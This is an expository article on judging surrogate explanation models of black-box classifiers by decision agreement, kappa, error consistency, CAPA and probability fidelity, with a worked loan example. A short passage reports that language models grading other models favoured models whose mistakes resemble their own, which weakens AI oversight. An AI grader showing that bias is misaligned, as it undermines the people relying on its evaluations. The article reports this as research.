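# Decision Preservation as a Test of Latent-Space and Surrogate Explanations

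## Black boxes, explanation models, and the difference between a decision and a probability

A black-box classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes (loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", scans into "tumour" and "no tumour") by a computation that people cannot inspect or cannot follow. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, often fit a second model to imitate the black box. This explanation model, or surrogate, is simple enough to read, but it is worth reading only if it behaves like the black box. Researchers can check whether the two models make the same decisions or whether they give the same probabilities. Decision preservation is the aim of keeping the decisions the same, and its simplest measure is decision agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models make the same decision.

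### What makes a classifier a black box

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box as a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not interpretable by humans. By that definition, a neural network with published weights is still a black box, and so is a system that combines learned models with old hand-written code. An outsider can only feed such a system an input and observe the output, which is the starting point of *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021).

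Commercial clinical models often come only as an interface that returns predictions, as Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained models on the records of a large stroke trial and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, study 32 of them through a tool that returned only predictions. Astra used its queries to write surrogates that matched the models' outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Liu and Yang also ran the audit on two neural networks with the weights loaded in the tool. R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, so access to the weights hardly helped. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, which is long for something meant to be readable, while a human analyst's version with 42 terms reached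 0.959.

### From a probability to a decision

Most classifiers compute a probability first and then make a decision. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, compares the first step to asking how likely rain is tomorrow and the second to asking whether to take an umbrella. By default, scikit-learn predicts the positive class when its probability is greater than 0.5. With three or more classes, the usual rule is to pick the class with the largest probability, so a class can win with 0.40 if the others have 0.35 and 0.25. With two classes, both rules give the same decision unless the probabilities are tied.

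The threshold does not have to be 0.5. Physicians looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, so they may want to act on a much lower probability. In a scikit-learn example, the best threshold for an insurance company's classifier, given the company's costs, is around 0.02. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to that value leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but a case with a probability of 0.10 goes from negative to positive. The decision therefore depends on both the model and the threshold, and comparing decisions requires knowing both.

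Thresholding discards the difference between a close call and an obvious case, since probabilities of .51 and .99 both become "approve". It also gives opposite decisions to some nearly equal probabilities, such as .49 and .51. The inputs at which the black box switches from one decision to the other form its decision boundary.

A surrogate can copy only the output its black box exposes, which may be a decision or a probability. Poyiadzi and colleagues define their black box as a function that returns 0 or 1. Liu and Yang's tool returned log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when the probability p is .5 and can be converted back to p.

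### Global and local surrogates

Ordinary training pairs each input with its true label. To train a surrogate, one replaces that label with the black box's output for the same input, and the training method can otherwise stay the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, notes that exact methods for building small decision trees and rule lists can be adapted to surrogates in this way.

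A global surrogate imitates the black box over all inputs, and a local one imitates it near a single input, usually the one someone wants explained. The local task is easier because a short stretch of a winding decision boundary may be nearly straight even when no straight line fits the whole boundary. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the drawback as lost coverage, since a surrogate that holds only in a tiny region is accurate but not very informative. The size of the region can also change the explanation. When they fitted simple linear classifiers to the same black box around one point of a two-feature toy problem, the weight on the first feature was positive for the widest region and negative for smaller ones.

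Three methods come up again and again in this literature, and they do not all copy the same thing.

TREPAN is a global method that copies a network's labels. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) used it to grow a decision tree that classifies inputs as a trained neural network does. The algorithm queries the network for the class of every training example, then generates artificial examples and queries their classes too, so that it never has to choose a split from too few examples.

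LIME is a local method that normally imitates the black box's probabilities. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) alter the input many times, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and obtain the black box's probability for each version. They then fit a short weighted sum to those probabilities by least squares, with the versions closest to the original counting most. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation.

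LORE, a local method from Guidotti and colleagues, explains a decision by fitting a small decision tree to the black box's decisions on artificial neighbours of the input. A genetic algorithm generates these neighbours, half with the same black-box decision as the input and half with the opposite one. The tree yields a rule for the decision and a set of counterfactual rules, which state the changes that would reverse it.

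The 2016 paper's definition of LIME allows a yes/no indicator in place of the probability, but the software is more restrictive. According to its documentation, classifier users should provide a function that outputs probabilities. The package also scores each fit by R². This matters because LIME is widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing the method by January 2025, and they list poor fidelity and unstable explanations among its known problems.

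LORE explains a decision with rules rather than a list of weights. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old without a job or a car. The rule denies the loan to anyone aged 25 or under who has no job and asks for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another grants it to a clerk with a car. These rules show which side of the decision boundary the applicant falls on, but not how far from it the bank's model placed the applicant.

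A tree that copies labels can still produce numbers that look like probabilities, and they are easy to misread. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), whose tool *REASONX* queries decision trees, explain that the confidence of a leaf in a surrogate tree is the estimated chance that the black box gives an input in that leaf the leaf's class. If a leaf shows .90 for "approve", the black box approves about nine in ten of the applicants who reach it, but it may have given each of those approvals a probability of only .51.

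### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the black box, while accuracy is how closely a model matches the truth. Craven and Shavlik measured both for surrogate decision trees, using the same test examples. On heart-disease data, the tree agreed with its neural network on 94.1% of examples and was correct on 81.8%.

Their results for promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, are odder. The tree matched the true class more often (87.6% of the examples) than it matched the network's prediction (85.7%). With only two classes, promoter or not, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the network's accuracy of 90.6% was 3 points above the tree's, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the examples and the tree alone on about 5.6%. The tree's correct answers in that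 second group improved on the network's but were failures as explanations of the network.

The reverse also happens, and is probably more common. A surrogate that copies a flawed model well will copy its flaws. Liu and Yang computed fidelity without using any patient's real outcome, and their surrogates scored very high on it. The stroke models themselves were only moderately good. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, they assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 79% of the time. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that Astra listed from the unaltered models, 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, against 6% for random pairs of variables. Some of the others may be real effects too weak to detect in that sample. But as Liu and Yang remark, a model may have learned noise, which a faithful description of it will include.

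A surrogate must still be faithful to the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. Where the surrogate differs from the black box, it gives the reader a clear explanation of something the black box does not do.

Two papers can both report high "fidelity" after comparing different outputs of the black box. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, define fidelity as how well the explanation mimics the black box's decisions. LIME's R² measures closeness to probabilities, and Liu and Yang's R² measures closeness to log-odds.

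### Encoders, decoders and latent space

Some explanation methods work on an encoded version of the input instead of the original. An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the input into a short list of numbers. A decoder turns such a list back into an input of the original kind. Developers typically train the two together so that the decoder's output resembles the encoder's input. The latent space is the space of all such lists, where each list is a point.

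A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 brightness values, which an encoder might reduce to ten numbers. Randomly changing the brightness values covers the digit in specks, but if training went well, slightly changing one of the ten numbers and decoding the result gives another believable digit, perhaps with more slant or a thicker stroke. Local surrogates need neighbours of the input to train on, and believable ones are hard to make by altering pixels directly. LIME, for example, greys out patches, which produces images unlike any photograph. The 2018 version of LORE handled only tables, and Guidotti and colleagues suggested extending it to images and text by first converting them to tabular form. Latent coordinates can serve as such a table, but its columns have no names, so a rule such as "coordinate 3 above 0.7" means nothing to a reader until someone decodes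 a few examples.

If E is the encoder and D the decoder, the reconstruction D(E(x)) is close to the input x but rarely identical to it. When x is near the decision boundary, a small difference can change the black box's decision. Label stability means that the black box gives the same decision for the input and its reconstruction. Without it, a method that works from the reconstruction may explain a decision about a slightly different input.

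### Ten loan applicants

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A bank's black box gives ten applicants the approval probabilities in the table below, and the bank approves anyone at .5 or more. (Scikit-learn's stricter "greater than 0.5" rule would give the same decisions, since no applicant has a probability of exactly .50.) Three surrogates approximate the black box.

Surrogate A reproduces the black box's probability for every applicant except 6, 7 and 8. The largest of these three errors is only .07, but each one moves an applicant across the approval threshold. Surrogate B gives a probability of .60 to everyone the black box approves and .40 to everyone it refuses. Surrogate C approves every applicant and gives no probabilities.

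| Applicant | Black box | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 approve | .95 approve | .60 approve | approve |
| 2 | .90 approve | .90 approve | .60 approve | approve |
| 3 | .85 approve | .85 approve | .60 approve | approve |
| 4 | .80 approve | .80 approve | .60 approve | approve |
| 5 | .75 approve | .75 approve | .60 approve | approve |
| 6 | .55 approve | .48 refuse | .60 approve | approve |
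| 7 | .52 approve | .49 refuse | .60 approve | approve |
| 8 | .45 refuse | .51 approve | .40 refuse | approve |
| 9 | .30 refuse | .30 refuse | .40 refuse | approve |
| 10 | .10 refuse | .10 refuse | .40 refuse | approve |

The table doesn't show who would have repaid the loan, because that would help judge the bank's model, not how well the surrogates explain it. Surrogate A refuses applicant 6, whom the bank approved. Surrogate B gives .60 to both applicant 1 and applicant 7, so a loan officer couldn't use it to tell how close applicant 7 came to a refusal. Surrogate C matches the bank on every applicant the bank approved, but no one could learn from it why the bank refuses loans. Which of the three explains the black box best?

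## How agreement on decisions is counted

If only decisions count, surrogate B explains the bank's model best. It makes the bank's decision for all ten applicants, while A and C each make it for seven. The score behind this ranking is decision agreement. Write f(x) for the black box's decision on an input x, and g(x) for the surrogate's. Over n inputs,

decision agreement = (1/n) × Σ match(x),

where match(x) is 1 if f(x) = g(x) and 0 otherwise. A scores 7/10, B 10/10 and C 7/10.

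*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to define surrogate fidelity for classifiers. It defines performance degradation separately, as the difference between the two models' accuracies divided by their average. Degradation can be zero even when the models often disagree. For example, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a yes/no task disagree on 20% of the inputs if they never err on the same one.

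The tie between A and C is odd, since C approves everybody and A at least tries to tell good applicants from bad.

### Unequal classes

C matches the bank on seven of the ten decisions only because C approves all ten and the bank approves seven. A confusion matrix, which counts each combination of decisions, shows this.

| | A approves | A refuses | C approves | C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank approves | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
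| Bank refuses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each row gives the agreement for one class. A matches five of the bank's seven approvals (71%) and two of its three refusals (67%). C matches every approval and no refusal.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for comparing two raters, compresses the matrix into one number. If a is the observed agreement and e the agreement to expect by chance, then

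κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

Chance agreement, e, is the agreement expected if each rater kept its usual proportions of decisions but assigned them without regard to the applicant. The bank approves 70% and A approves 60%, so e = .7 × .6 + .3 × .4 = .54, and A's kappa is (.70 − .54)/(1 − .54), or about .35. For C, e = .7 × 1 + .3 × 0 = .70, which equals C's actual agreement with the bank, so its kappa is 0. B's kappa is 1.

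Suppose a surrogate copies the black box's decision on some fraction of inputs and decides the rest at random, in the same class proportions as the black box. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa then equals the copied fraction. If the surrogate's own proportions differ, kappa is that fraction times a correction factor. For A the factor is .91, so with a kappa of .35, A behaves like a surrogate that copies about 38% of the bank's decisions and guesses the others.

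When the black box splits its decisions evenly between two classes, kappa is twice the agreement minus one, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of .90. The same agreement gives a kappa of 0 if the black box approves 95% of applicants and the surrogate approves all of them.

Precision, recall and F1 are the usual scores for a rare class, and they can be applied to surrogates by using the black box's decisions in place of the true labels. If refusal is the class of interest, precision is the share of the surrogate's refusals that the bank also refused (2/4 for A), recall is the share of the bank's refusals that the surrogate reproduces (2/3 for A), and F1 is their harmonic mean (.57 for A, 0 for C). But these scores depend on which class is chosen. If approval is the class of interest, C, which approves everyone, has a higher F1 than A (.82 against .77).

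Both problems appear in real results. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, explain models made of many decision trees by using a logic solver to select a few of the models' own rules. An input that no rule covers gets the most common class. They compared their rules with RuleFit, an older method that produces many more rules. One of their data sets holds nearly 300,000 census records, and 6% of the people in it earn more than $50,000. The table shows how well the surrogates reproduced the models' decisions on this data set, with high earners as the class of interest and each figure averaged over five test splits.

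| Model explained | Surrogate | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Their rules | .92 | .00 | .00 | .00 |
| Random forest | Their rules | .97 | .04 | .61 | .07 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | Their rules | .90 | .56 | .43 | .36 |
| Random forest | RuleFit | .96 | .05 | 1.00 | .09 |

An agreement of .96 or .97 is less impressive than it looks. RuleFit found all of the forest's high earners, but only by labelling about twenty people as high earners for each one the forest labelled. The figures imply that the forest labelled only about 0.2% of people as high earners, so a surrogate that labelled nobody a high earner would have agreed with it on roughly 99.8% of records, more than either method did.

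F1 errs in the other direction, making poor rules look good, on a chess data set from the same experiments, where the label is whether white can win. The rules drawn from the random forest have an agreement of .53, a precision of .53 and a recall of 1.00. This combination arises only if the rules label nearly every position a win, just as C approves every applicant. Their F1 is still .69, which looks respectable, while kappa would be about 0. Separate agreement figures for each class are harder to misread than any of these summaries, and with two classes they require only one extra number.

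### Agreement that comes from being right

Two accurate models agree on many inputs because both are right. Suppose a black box is 95% accurate on a yes/no task, a second model is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. Both are right on .95 × .90 = 85.5% of inputs and both are wrong on .05 × .10 = 0.5%. When both are wrong they also give the same answer, since there are only two options, so the models agree on 86% of inputs even though neither has learned anything from the other.

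Kappa does not remove this effect. If the two classes are equally common and each model errs equally often on both, chance agreement is .5 and kappa is .72, which looks like substantial copying.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare image classifiers with people, does remove it. The formula is the same as kappa's, but a is now the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if two models with those accuracies made errors independently. For the pair above, e is .86 and error consistency is 0. On a yes/no task, a is the decision agreement, so the agreement and the two accuracies are enough to calculate the score.

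Craven and Shavlik's surrogate trees can be reassessed this way. The promoter tree agreed with its network 85.7% of the time, but given their accuracies, independent errors would already have produced 80.5% agreement, so their error consistency is only about .27. The heart-disease tree does much better, with 94.1% agreement when independent errors could account for at most 74%.

Error consistency has limits as a score for surrogates. Unlike kappa, it requires true labels. Klein and colleagues prove that the score is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models is perfect, so a surrogate that matches a flawless black box on 99% of inputs scores 0. Unequal accuracies also cap the score. If two models are 95% and 90% accurate, they can agree on at most 95% of inputs, which limits their error consistency to .64. A high value is therefore good evidence that the surrogate has learned this particular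 black box's behaviour, but a low value may only mean that the black box makes few mistakes to copy.

### Adding probabilities: CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two further gaps in error consistency. It counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even different ones, which matters when there are three or more classes. It also uses only decisions, so it ignores how close the models' probabilities are.

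Their replacement is chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Let p(c) and q(c) be the probabilities that the two models give to class c, let p̄ and q̄ be the average probabilities they give to the correct class, and let K be the number of classes. Then

a = the average over all inputs of Σ p(c) × q(c), summed over the classes,

e = p̄ × q̄ + (1 − p̄) × (1 − q̄) / (K − 1),

CAPA = (a − e) / (1 − e).

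The observed term a is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The chance term e is the agreement expected from two independent models that are right as often as these are and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA for language models answering multiple-choice questions. K can vary between questions in that setting, so they average 1/(K − 1) over the questions. If probabilities are unavailable, the chosen class gets probability 1 and the others get 0. With two classes, CAPA then reduces to error consistency.

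When two models give one of two classes probabilities of .49 and .51, they choose different classes, so error consistency counts a mismatch. It counts a match when the probabilities are .99 and .51, because both models then choose that class. CAPA's observed agreement term, a, is almost the same in both cases, at .50 in the first and .51 in the second.

As a test of a surrogate, though, CAPA has a flaw. An exact copy of the black box does not get full marks, because a model that gives an applicant .52 would match its own random draws only about half the time. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 for this reason and argue that it is no problem for their purpose. In the loan example, a perfect copy of the bank's probabilities has an observed term of .67. A surrogate that makes the bank's decisions but gives each one a probability of 1 has an observed term of .75, higher than the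 perfect copy's. (The chance term would differ as well, and computing it requires knowing who repaid.)

CAPA was designed to measure whether language models share mistakes, and it seems to work for that purpose. When one model graded others' answers, it tended to give higher marks to models with which it had a higher CAPA. The correlation averaged .84 across the nine graders, and a relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. For checking a surrogate's probabilities, it would be better to measure their distance from the original model's probabilities directly.

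### Comparing with a model that never saw the black box

Error consistency and CAPA are both zero when models' errors are independent, but real errors rarely are. A blurred photograph or a sarcastic review is hard for nearly every model. Goel and colleagues also found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two models can therefore agree more often than independence predicts even if neither copied the other. One has to measure how much of their agreement comes from shared difficulty.

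Research on knowledge distillation offers a way to count agreement. Engineers train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. This is surrogate training, except that people don't need to be able to understand how the student works. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often students gave the same top answer as their teachers. But agreement also depends on accuracy, which the paper illustrates with three unrelated models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, but this doesn't make the 75% model a better copy.

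Their control is a second student, trained by the same procedure but from a different, independently trained teacher. They compare both students with the first teacher. If both agree with it about equally often, the agreement comes from competence at the task. If the first teacher's own student agrees more often, the extra agreement reflects what it learned from that teacher in particular.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the teacher was an ensemble of five networks. The best of many training recipes produced a student that agreed with the teacher on 86% of test images. In many cases, students of other teachers agreed with this teacher nearly as often, so most of the 86% was agreement that any two competent classifiers would show.

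In the same paper, Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher on only 200 handwritten digits, which left it about 85% accurate. Students trained on enough images agreed with it on more than 99% of test digits. A perfect classifier would have agreed with the teacher on only about 85%, so these students must have copied its mistakes.

Most of their experiments fall between these two. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single teacher was 79.4% accurate and its student 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5% of reviews. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 67.8%, so the error consistency is .58. A control is needed to determine how much of that comes from imitation and how much from reviews that would mislead any model.

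Few people who audit a black box can train a second one like it. An easier baseline is the surrogate's twin, a model of the same kind with the same settings and training inputs, but trained on the true labels instead of the black box's outputs. If a small tree that imitates a bank's model agrees with it on 93% of applicants, and a tree of the same size trained on actual repayments agrees with it on 91%, then imitation added two percentage points, because the second tree reached 91% without it.

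Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) use this baseline for distilled networks in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They train pairs of students that differ only in whether they learn from the teacher or from the labels. The difference in agreement with the teacher, which they call delta fidelity, is larger when the student gains more accuracy from having a teacher. This partly revises the finding by Stanton and colleagues that closer imitation often failed to make students more accurate. Students did not imitate their teachers perfectly on the harder image tasks in either study.

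The twin is a weaker control than the student of another teacher, because the student and its twin may differ in accuracy. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, the label-trained students in Lanzillotta and colleagues were right on about 35% of test images and the distilled ones on about 61%. A much more accurate student would agree more often with any good teacher. The surplus over the twin therefore measures the total effect of learning from the black box, including whatever the student learned about the task itself. The surplus is easier to read as imitation when the student and its twin are about equally accurate, so it makes sense to report both accuracies beside it. Where no true labels exist, as is common for commercial models, researchers can neither measure accuracy nor train the twin, and an agreement rate alone is hard to interpret.

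### Sampling error

Agreement on a test set is an estimate of agreement on all the inputs that the set represents. With 95 matches in 100 randomly drawn inputs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 matches in 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. If the ten loan applicants were a random sample, B's perfect score would be compatible with a true agreement as low as 72%, and A's 7/10 with anything from 40% to 89%. (These intervals use Wilson's method, which behaves better near 100% than the textbook "plus or minus" formula.)

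Small test sets also make it hard to rank surrogates. Suppose one surrogate matches the black box on 95 of 100 inputs and another matches it on 90 of the same 100. Only the inputs where exactly one surrogate matches help show which is better. In the case most favourable to the first surrogate, there are five such inputs and it matches on all of them. Five fair coin flips would all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even a five-point lead is not significant at the usual 5% level.

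Kappa and error consistency are even noisier than the agreement rate, because dividing by 1 − e, where e is the agreement expected by chance, magnifies any error in that rate. When chance agreement is 86%, a change of one percentage point in agreement changes error consistency by .07. *Beyond accuracy* notes that later work showed Cohen's approximate confidence interval for kappa to be wrong, so it can't be used to estimate this noise.

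Klein and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the score. This means drawing n inputs with replacement from the n test inputs, keeping the two models' responses to each input together, recomputing the score, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. In their simulations with a true error consistency of .5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 inputs, and it was wider for models that were almost always right or almost always wrong. When they applied the method to published comparisons of image classifiers with people, many of the reported differences between classifiers were too small to distinguish from noise. Papers that rank surrogates by a point or two of agreement on a few hundred inputs probably have the same problem.

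### Averages over groups

Overall agreement of 95% can mean 97% for four fifths of the applicants and 87% for the rest. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps between the sexes and between racial groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four data sets, fitted several kinds of surrogate to each model, and computed each group's agreement at a threshold of .5. The table gives their neural network results, in percentage points, for LIME and for a small decision tree fitted as a global surrogate.

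| Prediction and groups | LIME: worst group below average | LIME: gap between groups | Tree: worst group below average | Tree: gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The bar-exam data have five racial groups, so the gap between groups is an average over pairs of groups. The group with the lowest agreement can fall further below the overall average than this gap. LIME's average agreement was above 85% in every case, which would not have revealed a group 21 points lower.

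The gaps depend on how well the surrogate suits the black box. When the black box was a logistic regression, none of LIME's gaps exceeded 2.4 points, perhaps because both models use a weighted sum. On the income data, replacing LIME with a tree cut the gap between the sexes from 20.6 points to 3.4. Surrogates restricted to fewer features often had larger gaps, which is a problem because the purpose of a surrogate is to give a short explanation.

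Underrepresentation in training data can't fully explain the gaps between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports the explanation that minority groups are often underrepresented, which makes local linear approximations less stable for them. But in the income data, LIME's two figures together imply that the sex for which LIME did worse made up about two thirds of the people. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that gaps remained after they trained the black boxes on equal numbers from each group. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets, while oversampling minorities when fitting the trees did little on most of them.

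The harm a gap does depends on what the surrogate is used for. In the income data, the average signed difference between LIME's output and the network's differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. LIME would therefore have barely misled someone comparing average predictions for men and women, but someone using it to explain individual decisions would have been wrong far more often for one sex than for the other. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) warns that people may come to rely on incorrect model outputs as a result.

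Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) later investigated the causes of these gaps in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated data in which they could control the differences between two groups, and explained the resulting models with LIME. Gaps grew when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the link between features and outcome differed between the groups, and when the black box lacked a variable that affects the outcome. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. Tests on the income data gave the same result for the last two causes. Some of the disparity is therefore present in the data and the black box before anyone fits a surrogate.

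Fidelity can also differ between groups that are not legally protected, such as rich and poor areas. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts California house prices. Because this is regression, the fidelity score measures how close the surrogate's predictions are to the network's, not how often their decisions match, but it still varied between groups. The score was about .65 on ordinary test data and in high-income areas, and .29 in the poorest areas, where the network's behaviour was far from linear.

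Splitting a test set into groups also leaves fewer inputs in each. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 test inputs has 50 members, and 45 matches among them give an interval from 79% to 96%. To detect a ten-point shortfall in such a group, an auditor needs more of its members than a random sample would supply.

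## What agreement on decisions says about probabilities, and the reverse

Suppose the bank in the loan example raises its approval threshold from .5 to .7, so that it approves only applicants 1 to 5. Surrogate A gives .7 or more to exactly those five, so its agreement rises from 7/10 to 10/10. Surrogate B gives .60 to everyone it used to approve, so it now refuses all ten applicants, and its agreement falls from 10/10 to 5/10.

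Measures of probability fidelity do not depend on a threshold. The simplest is mean absolute error, the average distance between the black box's probability p and the surrogate's probability q. Another is KL divergence, which for two classes is

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

averaged over the inputs. It is zero when p = q, and it grows without limit as the surrogate's probability approaches 0 for an outcome that the black box considers possible.

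| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at a threshold of .5 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Agreement at a threshold of .7 | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mean absolute error | .016 | .183 |
| Mean KL divergence | .002 | .112 |

By either measure of probabilities A is far better, although B matches more decisions at the original threshold.

### Close probabilities and the boundary

Let t be the threshold, and let each model approve when its probability is at least t. The two decisions differ only if t lies between p and q, because one probability must fall below t and the other must not. In that case p is at least as close to t as it is to q. So for any tolerance ε, a disagreement requires either that p lies within ε of the threshold or that q lies more than ε from p. Writing P for the share of inputs,

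disagreement rate ≤ P(|p − t| ≤ ε) + P(|p − q| > ε).

The first term depends only on the black box and the threshold, so an auditor can compute it before fitting any surrogate. The second depends on the surrogate's errors. The inequality holds for every ε, so one can pick the value that gives the lowest total.

For surrogate A at a threshold of .5, setting ε = .07 gives a bound of 30%, because three of the ten applicants have a black-box probability within .07 of the threshold and none of A's errors exceeds .07. A's actual disagreement rate is also 30%. For B, no choice of ε brings the bound below 70%, although B never disagrees with the bank. The bound is an upper limit on the disagreement rate and often a poor estimate of it.

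Some papers report something close to the second term. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, select a few local surrogates to replace hundreds. They score the selection partly by its coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one selected surrogate has a loss of at most ε. If the loss is |p − q| and each input is assigned the surrogate with the lowest loss, the second term is one minus the coverage. With 95% coverage at ε = .05, and 4% of inputs within .05 of the threshold, the surrogates can disagree with the black box on at most 9% of inputs.

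A mean error gives a much weaker guarantee. When a black box's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a surrogate with a mean absolute error of .01 changes about 1% of decisions if its errors are small and independent of p. But a surrogate that is exact except within .1 of the threshold, where it moves every probability just across the threshold, reverses 20% of decisions with the same mean error. Surrogate A shows this pattern on a small scale, since all of its errors fall on the three applicants closest to .5.

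### Same decisions, distant probabilities

Agreement on decisions guarantees very little about how close the probabilities are, because any rescaling that keeps each probability on the same side of the threshold leaves agreement at 100%. For example, dividing a model's log-odds by ten turns .95 into .57 and .10 into .45 but changes no decision at a threshold of .5. A surrogate that rounds every probability to 0 or 1 also preserves every decision at that threshold, but its KL divergence from the black box is infinite.

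Full agreement on decisions at a threshold of .5 implies only that the surrogate's and the black box's probabilities for any case differ by no more than .5. At a threshold of .02, like the one in scikit-learn's insurance example, agreement implies even less about the positive cases, because the surrogate could give .03 where the black box gives .99.

Agreement at several thresholds constrains the probabilities more than agreement at one. If two models make the same decisions at thresholds of .1, .2 and so on up to .9, their probabilities for each case lie in the same tenth of the scale and differ by at most .1.

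### Averaging over every threshold

Taking this to its limit gives an exact identity. For a single input, the two decisions differ at the thresholds between p and q and at no others. Those thresholds form a stretch of length |p − q|, so a threshold drawn evenly from 0 to 1 lands in it with probability |p − q|. Now average over the inputs. Let D(t) be the disagreement rate at threshold t. Since the order of averaging makes no difference,

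∫₀¹ D(t) dt = mean of |p − q|.

The mean absolute error is the disagreement rate averaged over all thresholds. Surrogate A disagrees with the bank's model on 30% of applicants for thresholds between .49 and .51, on fewer just outside that range, and on none below .45 or above .55. Its mean error is therefore only 1.6%. Surrogate B disagrees on no applicants for thresholds between .45 and .52, but on half of them for thresholds between .60 and .75, and its mean error is 18.3%. At the bank's original threshold of .5, A's disagreement rate is at its highest, 30%, while B's is zero.

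So probability fidelity is expected decision agreement for a user who considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely. Few users know so little about the threshold. If a loan officer expects it to fall between .4 and .6, only the part of each gap inside that range matters, and the expected disagreement is 8% for A and 9% for B. More generally, if W(t) is the probability that the threshold is t or lower, the expected disagreement is the mean of |W(p) − W(q)|.

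Squared error, which LIME minimises, has a similar interpretation. Suppose each disagreement counts in proportion to the distance between p and the threshold. At a threshold of .5, reversing a decision made at .95 then counts nine times as much as reversing one made at .55. For a single input, the weighted disagreement averaged over all thresholds is (p − q)²/2. A least-squares fit therefore penalises reversals of clear decisions heavily and reversals of close calls hardly at all.

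### More than two classes

With several classes, the probability of one class may not determine which class is most probable. LIME fits a separate weighted sum for each class. Suppose its surrogate for "golden retriever" gives .40 for a photograph. That class is the most probable if every other class has less, but not if "Labrador retriever" has .45. Sokol and Flach (2025) point out in *LIMETREE* that a surrogate for one class cannot distinguish these cases when its probability is .5 or lower. The exception is a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because some other class must then have a higher one. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, a probability from .001 to .5 still doesn't determine whether the class is the most probable.

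Surrogates fitted separately to each class are hard to compare. Independent linear fits can give values below 0 or above 1, and they may rely on different features, so the reader has to work out why one class beat another. Training a single surrogate on the winning class loses the margin, just as thresholding does with two classes. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *LIMEtree* (2020), a win by .49 to .48 looks the same as a win with .98.

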